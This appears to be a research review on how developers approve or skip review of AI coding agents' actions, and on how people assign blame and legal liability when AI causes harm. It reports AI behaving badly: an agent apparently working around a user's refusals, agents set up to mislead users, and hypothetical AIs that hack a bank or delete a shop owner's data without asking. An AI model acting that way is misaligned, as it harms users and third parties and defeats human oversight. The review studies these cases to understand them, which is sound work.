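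Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 65 of the other 97 (67%). This gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance in a survey of this size, but a moderate difference in either direction is also possible.

The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes developers who approve every web search without close review but study every command that deletes something. For single types of action, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secret or sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services. Wu and colleagues also did not ask which commands developers had already permitted in their settings. They treat approval without close review as a habit, though that habit may be sensible for a familiar command.

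Developers who read diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. But people who read diffs may just be more careful in general.

### How much depends on the developer

Developers also rated how independently they let agents work in eleven activities, such as planning, testing and writing documentation, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Wu and colleagues used a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

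rating = overall average + developer's usual level + activity's usual level + remainder

The autonomy that developers gave agents varied more with the developer than with the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities accounted for 2.1%. In testing, 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy, compared with 34% in planning, but ratings for both activities spanned the full scale.

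A folk theory could explain part of the difference between developers. If a developer supervises every agent closely because she sees it as an actor, the effect would appear in the 27.6%. But that share would also include the effects of her experience, her tolerance for risk, her employer's rules and any tendency to pick high numbers on a scale. The remaining 70.3% is what neither the developer's usual level nor the activity's usual level explains. It includes measurement error and the particular activities in which a developer trusts agents more than she usually does.

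Developers who granted agents more autonomy did not compensate with closer review or more safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in each of the eleven activities with approval of each of the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs, higher autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review. They found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards such as restricted access.

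### Developers who know about incidents

In this survey, developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as agents writing passwords into code, reported approving agents' actions less carefully than those who knew of none. In the first group, 103 of 147 (70%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 20 of 46 (43%) in the second.

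Wu and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds in a group are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't:

- Aware of an incident or worrying practice: 103 ÷ 44 = 2.34
- Not aware of any: 20 ÷ 26 = 0.77

Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3, where 1 would mean no difference. (The paper's figure is 3.02, from a slightly different estimation method.) The aware developers were about 1.6 times as likely to approve without close review (70% versus 43%), not three times as likely. The estimate is rough because the smaller group had only 46 people. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.46 to 6.38.

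The odds ratio fell only to 2.76 when Wu and colleagues used a regression to compare developers who were alike in how often they use agents, how many months they have used them and how they joined the survey. Heavy use could otherwise have explained the association, because someone who works with agents all day hears about more incidents and also has more requests to click through.

This adjustment does not rule out the explanation. Half of the sample used agents daily, and one daily user may run a single agent for ten minutes while another runs several from morning to evening. The survey did not measure how many requests each developer received, which is the part of heavy use that should matter most. The causation could also run the other way, because developers who approve carelessly are likely to have had an incident of their own. People who tick many boxes in a survey will also seem both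 well informed and lax, although the result held when the researchers left out twelve respondents who gave the same answer for all seven types of action.

The developers who knew of no incidents reported the closest review. This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes developers careless, but it is evidence against the hope that awareness is enough to ensure close review. Wash and Rader, by contrast, found that home computer users with the weakest beliefs about threats were the least likely to report taking precautions. Among the developers, those who worked on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported less close review than the rest for six of the seven types of action.

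### What developers think happens out of sight

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, came closer to studying folk theories. They interviewed 18 software practitioners about what agents do on their computers and how they answer the agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 people on the same topics.

Almost half of the interviewees said they understood agents only partly or not at all, whereas 73% of survey respondents said they understood them fully. People may find it easier to tick a box for full understanding than to explain an agent to a researcher. The interviewees were mostly confident about what they could see, such as the changed files and the log of commands. They were less sure how an agent decides when to ask permission, where their data goes, and what its sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent starts) are doing. One interviewee understood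 the basic principles of machine learning but still didn't know what the code editor was doing in the background.

The confident survey respondents also had doubts, since 63% of the sample said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee trusted the tool but said this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

Developers' theories about coding agents concern what an agent can access and who receives the data, and have less to do with minds than the theories of people with AI companions. Developers talk about an agent as having a will when they are at odds with it. One interviewee, debugging with OpenAI's agent Codex, refused several of its requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee concluded that it had ignored instructions and found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look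 for another route after a refusal, so this one may have respected every limit, though the interviewee had no way to tell.

A developer who sees a coding agent as a tool would expect a refusal to work like a switch and end the attempt. One who sees it as an actor that chooses its own means would expect it to try another way, and would have a reason to rule out the goal as well as the particular command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that coding tools let users do this, for example by forbidding anything that requires a password instead of refusing access to one password file.

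Most of the rules people applied to requests would make sense whether they saw the agent as a tool or as an actor. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to let an agent read than to let it change things, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% would never grant access to sensitive data. A developer may refuse a deletion because she thinks the agent could choose badly or that faulty software could misfire, and a survey of refusals would not show which reason she had.

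Other researchers have asked how developers think of the agent without measuring what they approve. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the writings of four prominent early users and then surveyed developers about what "collaboration" with an agent means. Most described dividing the work into steps for the human, steps for the agent and steps they do together. Agents did much more of the work in 2026 than in 2025, but developers still held humans accountable for it. Holding humans accountable fits the tool view, but people who call the work a collaboration may also believe that the agent makes choices of its own. Asking the same people the questions from this study and from Wu and colleagues' survey could show whether developers who describe the agent as a partner read its requests more closely.

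### Does fatigue explain it?

Without such a study, other explanations for hasty approval need testing first, because they could apply whether a developer sees an agent as a tool or as an actor. The most popular explanation is approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak blame it for careless approvals in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, and so does Anthropic. Anthropic and Gomes and McPeak's company both offer an automated check as an alternative to asking the developer, so both have an interest in that explanation being accepted.

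Anthropic's most quoted evidence is that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier account. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because if only one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfectly attentive developer will approve 99% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual requests. This shows that they don't approve everything, but people can reject a plan for many reasons that wouldn't apply to a command that installs a package, such as wanting the work done differently.

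A better test is to insert a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

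The decline is consistent with fatigue, although testers who click fast may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. But fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% approved the dangerous command near the start. The testers worked in a special environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have cared less than they normally would. Some may also have picked up the habit of clicking through requests in their ordinary work.

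Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people approved actions hastily even when they had little time to get tired. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, which Yan calls overreach. One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an automated check let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

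| How permissions worked | Requests per person | Overreach requests approved | Overreach actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Automated check, then ask | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who saw all 18 requests approved the least overreach, the opposite of what we would expect if the number of requests wore people down. People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the resulting requests. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with safety. All three groups reported feeling in control.

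Yan's comparison has weaknesses. The designs differed in several ways, and some people in the standing-rules group were recruited in a later round that assigned everyone to that group. Also, not every approval was careless. Most participants in all three groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have wanted it to. They seem less likely to have wanted it to read their private messages, which 35% of those who saw every request allowed.

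### Workload and convenience

Developers may also skip a check because they have too much else to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that users of an agent have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that, with three hours to deliver something, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything. The twelve regular users of generative AI in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake and when they felt confident in the AI.

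The survey evidence on workload is weaker. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 83% said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Those who found permission requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand. This correlation is small (0.22) and concerns approving code rather than approving what agents ask to do. None of these researchers gave some developers a deadline and others plenty of time, so their studies can't show whether time pressure itself makes people approve more.

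Developers may choose to skip permission requests for convenience, even when they aren't tired. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. Fatigue from requests in the same session can't explain that choice, though fatigue from earlier sessions might. About half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make requests go away, and only 3 said they read requests carefully.

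One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees explained this by saying that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically. In 31 reports, some of them also among those 80, the user had approved a request that did not make the command's effects clear.

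Even developers who are neither tired nor lazy may pay little attention to unclear requests, because they gain little from reading a request that doesn't tell them what will happen. Better displays might therefore improve safety more than appeals to pay attention. Wu and colleagues' finding about diffs is consistent with this, and they propose testing whether a preview of a command's effects improves developers' decisions or only makes them more confident.

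### Trust after repeated success

People might also check less because they have good reason to trust the agent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents were more likely to grant permission when experience or reputation had led them to trust the tool or its maker, and 32% watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees examined an AI's work at first, but after it had gone well for a while decided to "let it do it".

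Dissanayake and colleagues followed up with a laboratory study of 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests missed, and in two others, a defect that made the tests fail. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

Participants left the hidden defect in place in 43 of 71 attempts. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 attempts, they did more than run the required tests, but often this meant rerunning the same example or asking the agent to check its own work. Better Python programmers found more of the defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

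A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the tests had failed, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have restored their trust, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

The study tested how people check code and gave participants no dangerous commands to approve, but it still shows why trust based on success can mislead. An agent's record on a hundred routine commands is strong evidence about the next routine command but very little evidence about a rare destructive one. A trusting user may also miss deliberate deception. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had set up to mislead them, and 8.6% noticed.

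A developer with this kind of trust could see the agent as either an actor or a tool. Developers stop checking a reliable colleague, and they also stop checking a reliable compiler, the program that turns their code into something a computer can run. To find out which view developers hold, researchers would have to ask whether they trust the agent to choose well or to do only what they told it to.

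### Less care, or a different kind of care?

Experienced users approve less by hand but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code session records from users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.

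Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. These data are records of what people did, so they are more reliable evidence of behavior than the surveys. Similarly, 57% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

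However, interruptions could rise without anyone paying closer attention. A developer who approves every step can stop a bad command by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so she will interrupt some commands she would previously have refused. The experienced group is also unusual. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who found the agent hard to control may have quit long before reaching 750 sessions.

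When Anthropic had its Claude model sort half a million interruptions by reason, the largest group (32%) supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Much of this watching serves to get the work done properly. It may also catch a dangerous action, but most people aren't looking for one.

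Some developers rely on other protections instead of their own attention. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers had one agent review another's work, sometimes for several rounds, before they looked at it themselves. Others limit the damage an agent can do. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention to requests when the agent was working in a sandbox, and half of the survey respondents set limits before the agent started. A developer who limits an agent and then stops reading its requests may be safer than one who gives it full access and reads them all. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that developers do not generally compensate in this way, since those who granted more autonomy did not report more safeguards.

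Whether watching an agent can replace approving its actions also depends on whether those actions can be stopped in time or undone. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface. But a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone can stop it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, whose agent had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive, keeps backups and prefers to do any justified deleting personally.

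## Who gets the blame when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent can harm people other than its user, and a user who expects others to blame the agent has one less reason to check its work. Researchers have mostly studied blame by giving people stories in which an AI causes harm and asking who is to blame. Participants blamed the AI more when it chose how to reach its goal, but they also blamed the humans involved, especially the developer. These studies don't measure the precautions people take, and only some measure what participants think an AI is.

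### An AI that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with variations on one story. Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning banks or crime. The AI decides that hacking is the most efficient option and breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

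Participants rated the AI and the user separately, from 0 to 100, on four questions:

- how far each of them caused the losses
- how much blame each deserved
- how far each could have foreseen the losses
- how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

The question about causes measures causal responsibility, which is how much people think a party's actions caused an outcome. This can differ from blame, since a careful driver may cause an accident without deserving blame for it. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame both fully.

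In Study 1, 50 people gave the AI an average rating of 80.4 for causality and the user 42.2. For blame, the averages were 78.4 for the AI and 45.0 for the user. Participants also thought the AI was better able to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1). Of the explanations they gave for their ratings, 26% referred to intentions or to what a party could foresee, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a norm.

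People disagreed widely about how much to blame the user. Their ratings averaged 45 with a standard deviation of 35 points, so many thought him nearly innocent and many thought him seriously at fault.

### Who chose the goal and who chose the means

In Study 2, Carro and Lagnado gave about 160 people one of three versions of the story. In the first, Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into bank accounts, so he chooses both the goal and the means. The second repeats the story from Study 1, in which he chooses the goal and the AI chooses the means. In the third, he only tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank without being asked.

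| Who chose what | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Causality: AI | Causality: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 47.4 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 73.7 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 73.2 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Someone with the tool view expects an AI like the one in the top row, and someone with the actor view expects one like those in the other rows. In a real incident, a person with the actor view might therefore blame the agent more and its user less. But Carro and Lagnado didn't test this, because the story they gave participants specified who had chosen what.

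Blame for the user, Brown, fell by 37 points when the AI chose the means, but the AI's autonomy may explain only part of this. When Brown chose the means, he is described as a malicious user and orders a crime. He makes only a vague request in the version where the AI chose them, so people had less to blame him for, whatever they thought of the AI. The ratings of the AI's blame are better evidence about autonomy, because the AI commits the same hack in both versions and got 26 more points of blame when the hack was its own idea.

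Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the method made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected a gradual effect. Perhaps choosing a criminal method was already enough to make the AI look like the culprit. More surprisingly, the user still received 49 points of blame when he had asked for nothing. Some participants may have been unwilling to leave the humans in the story blameless, but the study can't confirm this.

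Carro and Lagnado explain the pattern with psychologist Mark Alicke's theory that people blame someone according to how much control they had over a harm. In this theory, control depends on whether the person acted freely, caused the harm, and wanted or foresaw it. An AI that follows an order to hack a bank causes the harm, but it seems to act less freely than one that comes up with the idea itself. The researchers did not ask participants how much control they thought each party had, so this explanation remains untested.

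### The same act by a human and by an AI

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Either the AI told him to hack the bank, or he chose hacking as a way to make money. The researchers compared the ratings with those from Study 2. The table shows how much blame each act received.

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
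|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on instruction | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Told the other to make money quickly | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank in order to make money | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human scored 20 to 40 points higher than the AI for the same act. The gap was widest for hacking on instruction. This fits the explanation about control, because a person can refuse an order and people may doubt that an AI can. However, each row compares two separate groups of participants, and those in Study 3 were about seven years older on average. A story in which an AI orders a man to rob a bank is also less familiar than the reverse, which may have affected the ratings.

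### Adding the developer and splitting the AI

Real incidents also involve the company that made the AI. In Study 4, 159 people read a version that included the developer. In the story where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and had released it anyway to beat competitors. In the story where the AI chose the means, the developer had skipped security tests that experts said could have predicted the failure.

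People blamed the developer heavily either way (77.8 and 82.2 points). When the AI chose the means, they blamed the developer more than the AI (68.5) and much more than the user (36.4).

Adding the developer lowered that user's blame rating from 49.7 in Study 2 to 36.4 and his causality rating from 50.9 to 38.1. The AI's ratings did not fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human in the story changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI. Their statistics don't fully support this, because the AI's blame rating also fell, by 5 points, and that decline did not differ significantly from the user's in a direct test.

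This version of the story also contains the only lapse in supervision in the five studies. Brown makes his request, then leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping. The developer points out that users are supposed to watch the AI continuously. Doing so might have caught the hack in time. Yet people blamed Brown less than the user in Study 2, whose story didn't mention supervision. This doesn't prove that they thought watching was unnecessary, because this version added a negligent developer along with the shopping trip. If participants saw the developer's remark as an excuse, it could even have made Brown look better.

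In Study 5, the researchers split the AI into two parts. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" with access to the necessary resources carried them out. When the AI chose the means, people gave the tool 79.3 points of blame and the language model 69.9. Autonomy doesn't explain this difference well, because the language model did the planning and directed the tool. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people blamed the tool more because it was closer to the harm, as earlier research had found when one human instructs another.

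The user's blame fell the most when the story divided the AI into parts. It was 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the story treated the AI as a single system. Participants rated everyone separately, so they could blame the extra part without blaming him less. Describing the AI in more detail may have drawn attention away from him. When he had ordered the hack, dividing the AI made no such difference, and his blame was 92.9.

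### Blaming an AI that seems to have a mind

Carro and Lagnado varied what the AI did. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) instead studied whether people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it. The data come from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The scenarios resembled real failures, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas.

In Joo's first study, 180 people divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received 8% on average. People who saw more agency or more capacity for experience in the AI gave it a larger share (correlations of 0.36 and 0.39). Each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind went with about 4 percentage points more for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

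Joo's second study varied how much of a mind people saw in the AI. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. They blamed the AI somewhat more than people who read about a nameless program (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale). But they did not blame any of the humans less, and if anything they blamed the programmer and the company slightly more.

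In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100% of the responsibility, this time for an AI showing violent videos to a child. They assigned 10.2% to an AI called Tony, described as able to "make intentional decisions" and as liking to play the guitar, and 5.8% to an AI without this description. The company's share was 23.2% with the description and 29.5% without it. Both differences were only just significant in a one-sided test and would not have been significant in the more usual two-sided test.

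Joo describes the company's lower share as a sign of scapegoating, but the shares had to add up to 100%, so a higher share for the AI had to lower someone else's. The company's blame did not fall in the study that let people rate each party freely. Tony's story also included a team that managed the AI and helped make the final decisions about which videos were safe. This team, the closest party to a supervisor, received about 30% of the responsibility whether or not the AI seemed to have a mind. Joo did not ask about users, so the results don't show that a user escapes blame when people see a mind in her agent.

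### Do people blame machines more than humans?

Earlier studies conflict on whether people blame AI more or less than humans. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 participants read about a decision by a human, an AI or a corporation that put others at risk. When the decision led to harm, participants blamed the AI least, according to *The AI Double Standard* (2024). Other studies that Carro and Lagnado cite found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, and blamed humans and AI about equally in healthcare. In a moral dilemma, people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several others.

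Findings on blame conflict partly because studies make different comparisons. Some compare an AI with a human who did the same thing in another version of the story, while others compare it with a human who did something else in the same story. Carro and Lagnado's own studies had opposite results for this reason. In Study 1, people blamed the AI more than the user, because it had chosen to hack a bank and he had only asked for money. In Study 3, people blamed a human hacker more than an AI hacker.

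A third kind of study compares one machine with another. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for failing at a task. People also gave more blame or credit to a robot that acted autonomously, even when its autonomous behaviour had not affected the result. These findings agree with Joo's. They are also compatible with people blaming machines less than humans, because an AI that seems more like a person can be blamed more than other machines and still be blamed less than a person would be.

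These distinctions don't resolve every disagreement between studies. In research on automated cars, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the human more when the human and the car both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. The way researchers ask also matters. Joo's participants gave the AI 8% of the responsibility when they had to divide it up, whereas Carro and Lagnado's gave it 78 out of 100 on a separate scale. The stories also differed, and choosing to rob a bank seems more deliberate than mislabeling a photo.

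### When the AI cannot be at fault

A court can't order an AI to pay, because an AI is not a legal person. Jurors who think an AI was at fault must assign its share of the fault to someone else or to no one. To find out who gets that share, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans with university degrees act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which a victim sued an AI's user and its deployer, the company that had developed the AI and offered it to the public.

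The participants first learned that an action counts as legally relevant fault if a reasonably careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of this kind was foreseeable. In Phase 1 they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In Phase 2 they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

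In one of the cases, an AI agent deletes a shop owner's data. Mr. V runs an online shop and shares a server with his neighbour Mr. U, who owns a restaurant. Mr. V manages the server but ignores two emails recommending backups and clear labels. Mr. U gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds Mr. V's files. The AI finds that the server is full. It assumes that order data older than a week is useless and deletes it without asking, which costs Mr. V $100,000.

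Although participants could blame the AI, only 36% of the 190 who passed the attention checks for both cases gave it some fault in at least one of them. Participants assigned it fault in 37% of the judgments about the deleted data and in 10% of those about a weight-loss plan, where the AI had given a proper warning.

Those who did blame the AI had different ideas of what it was. One treated it as an actor, giving it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and giving its deployer no separate blame. Another came close to treating it as a tool, reasoning that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to, but still gave it 35% of the fault.

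Nguyen and colleagues also asked everyone how much agency and experience they saw in the AI systems they used. The answers were at most weakly related to how much people blamed the AI (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). Joo asked about the AI in the story instead, and found correlations about three times as large. A person may think that ChatGPT has no mind and still imagine one for an AI that deletes a neighbour's records. The legal training may also have steered the mock jurors away from their first impressions.

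### Where the AI's share went

The researchers use "blame leakage" for the part of the AI's fault that moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. How much moves this way depends on what a person thinks should have happened. For example, in Phase 1 of a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants each assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

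If the deployer inherits everything, the new shares are 10%, 55% and 35%, and nothing leaks. One of the three participants chose exactly these numbers. Another possibility is to keep the humans' and the company's shares in the same proportions and scale them up to 100%:

new share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's share)

For the deployer, this gives 100 × 40 ÷ 85, or about 47%. The victim gets 12% and the user 41%. A second participant chose these shares. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, so the deployer's share was lower than the 40% it had before the AI was removed from the case.

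Participants had blamed the AI in 97 judgments. In 71 of them (73%), the deployer took on less than the AI's full share of the blame, and the user's share rose in 48. If the AI's blame is instead divided among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, the deployer received less than its expected share in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

The lower figure is better evidence that people turned against victims and users. When one party can't pay, American courts usually scale the other parties' shares in proportion, so a juror who does the same is not treating anyone unusually harshly. Some of the remaining changes may also be ordinary variation between attempts, since no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still available.

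Both figures are unfavorable for a user who counts on the AI to take the blame. Most jurors in this study assigned the AI no blame, and when the others had to move its share, the user often received some of it. People who skipped precautions were also blamed. When the AI was removed from the deleted-data case, participants gave Mr. V an average of 41% of the fault for his own loss. The materials had stressed that he was responsible for the server and could have made backups.

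### Liability cliffs

Jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and legal rules use those percentages to determine damages. Some American rules set thresholds at which a difference of one percentage point can decide whether a victim gets paid or how much a defendant owes. Nguyen and colleagues call these thresholds liability cliffs and tested four.

| Rule | What happens at the cliff |
|---|---|
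| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault at all gets nothing |
| Modified comparative negligence | A victim with 50% or more of the fault gets nothing |
| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect everything owed from any defendant with at least 1% of the fault |
| Modified joint and several liability | The victim can collect everything owed from a defendant with at least 51% of the fault |

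Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and the jury assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 20% to the deployer and 70% to the user. If each party is liable only for its own share, the deployer owes $20,000 and the user $70,000. If the user has no money, the victim gets only the deployer's $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $90,000 from the deployer. Under contributory negligence, the victim gets nothing because they were partly at fault.

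In Phase 3, two-thirds of the participants learned one of these rules, and the others learned rules without cliffs. They divided the fault again while a calculator showed what their percentages would mean in dollars. Few adjusted the percentages to protect the victim's compensation, as jurors who feel sorry for a victim might. Participants crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 judgments under a rule with a cliff, compared with 3 of 131 without one. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to keep the compensation. Those who explained a crossing cited the facts of the case and did not mention the money.

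None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself. Together they raised the share of judgments that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

The researchers propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. They mainly want to let victims collect from companies, which usually have more money than users. But a careless user could also owe the full compensation even if she bore only a small share of the fault, which would give her a strong reason to take precautions if she knew about the rule.

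### The moral crumple zone

People who supervise machines may get more blame than they deserve. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. A front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to "human error". The plant's managers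 had known for weeks about problems with the part that failed first and kept the reactor running.

Elish acknowledges that the operators did make mistakes. The best argument for the idea is that people can easily see a mistake by the last person to touch a system, but not the design and budget decisions that made the mistake likely. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that the nearest human is often the easiest one to sue. It gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system and becomes a "liability sink" for its errors.

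A developer who approves an agent's commands could become a crumple zone. If the approval request shows only a script's name and the script deletes a database, the record will still show that she approved it. But a user who could have kept the agent out of the database and chose not to is not a crumple zone, because that user had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The accidents Elish describes illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

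Carro and Lagnado's story about the shopping trip is a small test of whether a company can create a crumple zone by blaming the user. The developer in the story says that the user should have been watching, but participants still blamed the developer far more than the user. However, the participants had read about the missing security tests. People who read the early newspaper reports on Three Mile Island knew much less about its managers, so whether a crumple zone forms may depend on how quickly such facts come out.

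People in this position may also see their own responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants could choose from six responses, or from only four, two or one when an AI ruled out the others as unsafe. They could also reject all the available responses. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

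Participants who had only one possible response felt less responsible for the crash than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of options did not affect how responsible they considered the developer. So an AI's involvement alone doesn't seem to make supervisors feel less responsible, as long as they have a real choice.

A developer responding to a coding agent's request is in a similar position to the participants with one option, because the developer sees one command and can only allow or refuse it. But refusing a destructive command prevents the damage, whereas refusing the option could not save the drone. Participants with one option also decided faster, but this doesn't show that they took less care, because they had fewer options to compare and the one they were given had been correct in all the earlier emergencies.

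### "The AI did it"

Critics of autonomous machines also have the opposite worry, that people will blame the machine and nobody will answer for the harm. Philosophers call a related problem the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and no human controlled or foresaw its behaviour well enough to be fairly held responsible. Companies and users could exploit this idea by calling an agent autonomous whenever it does damage.

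In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

California has since banned the argument. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not claim in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Because it covers users, the bookkeeper couldn't use this defence if her agent harmed a client.

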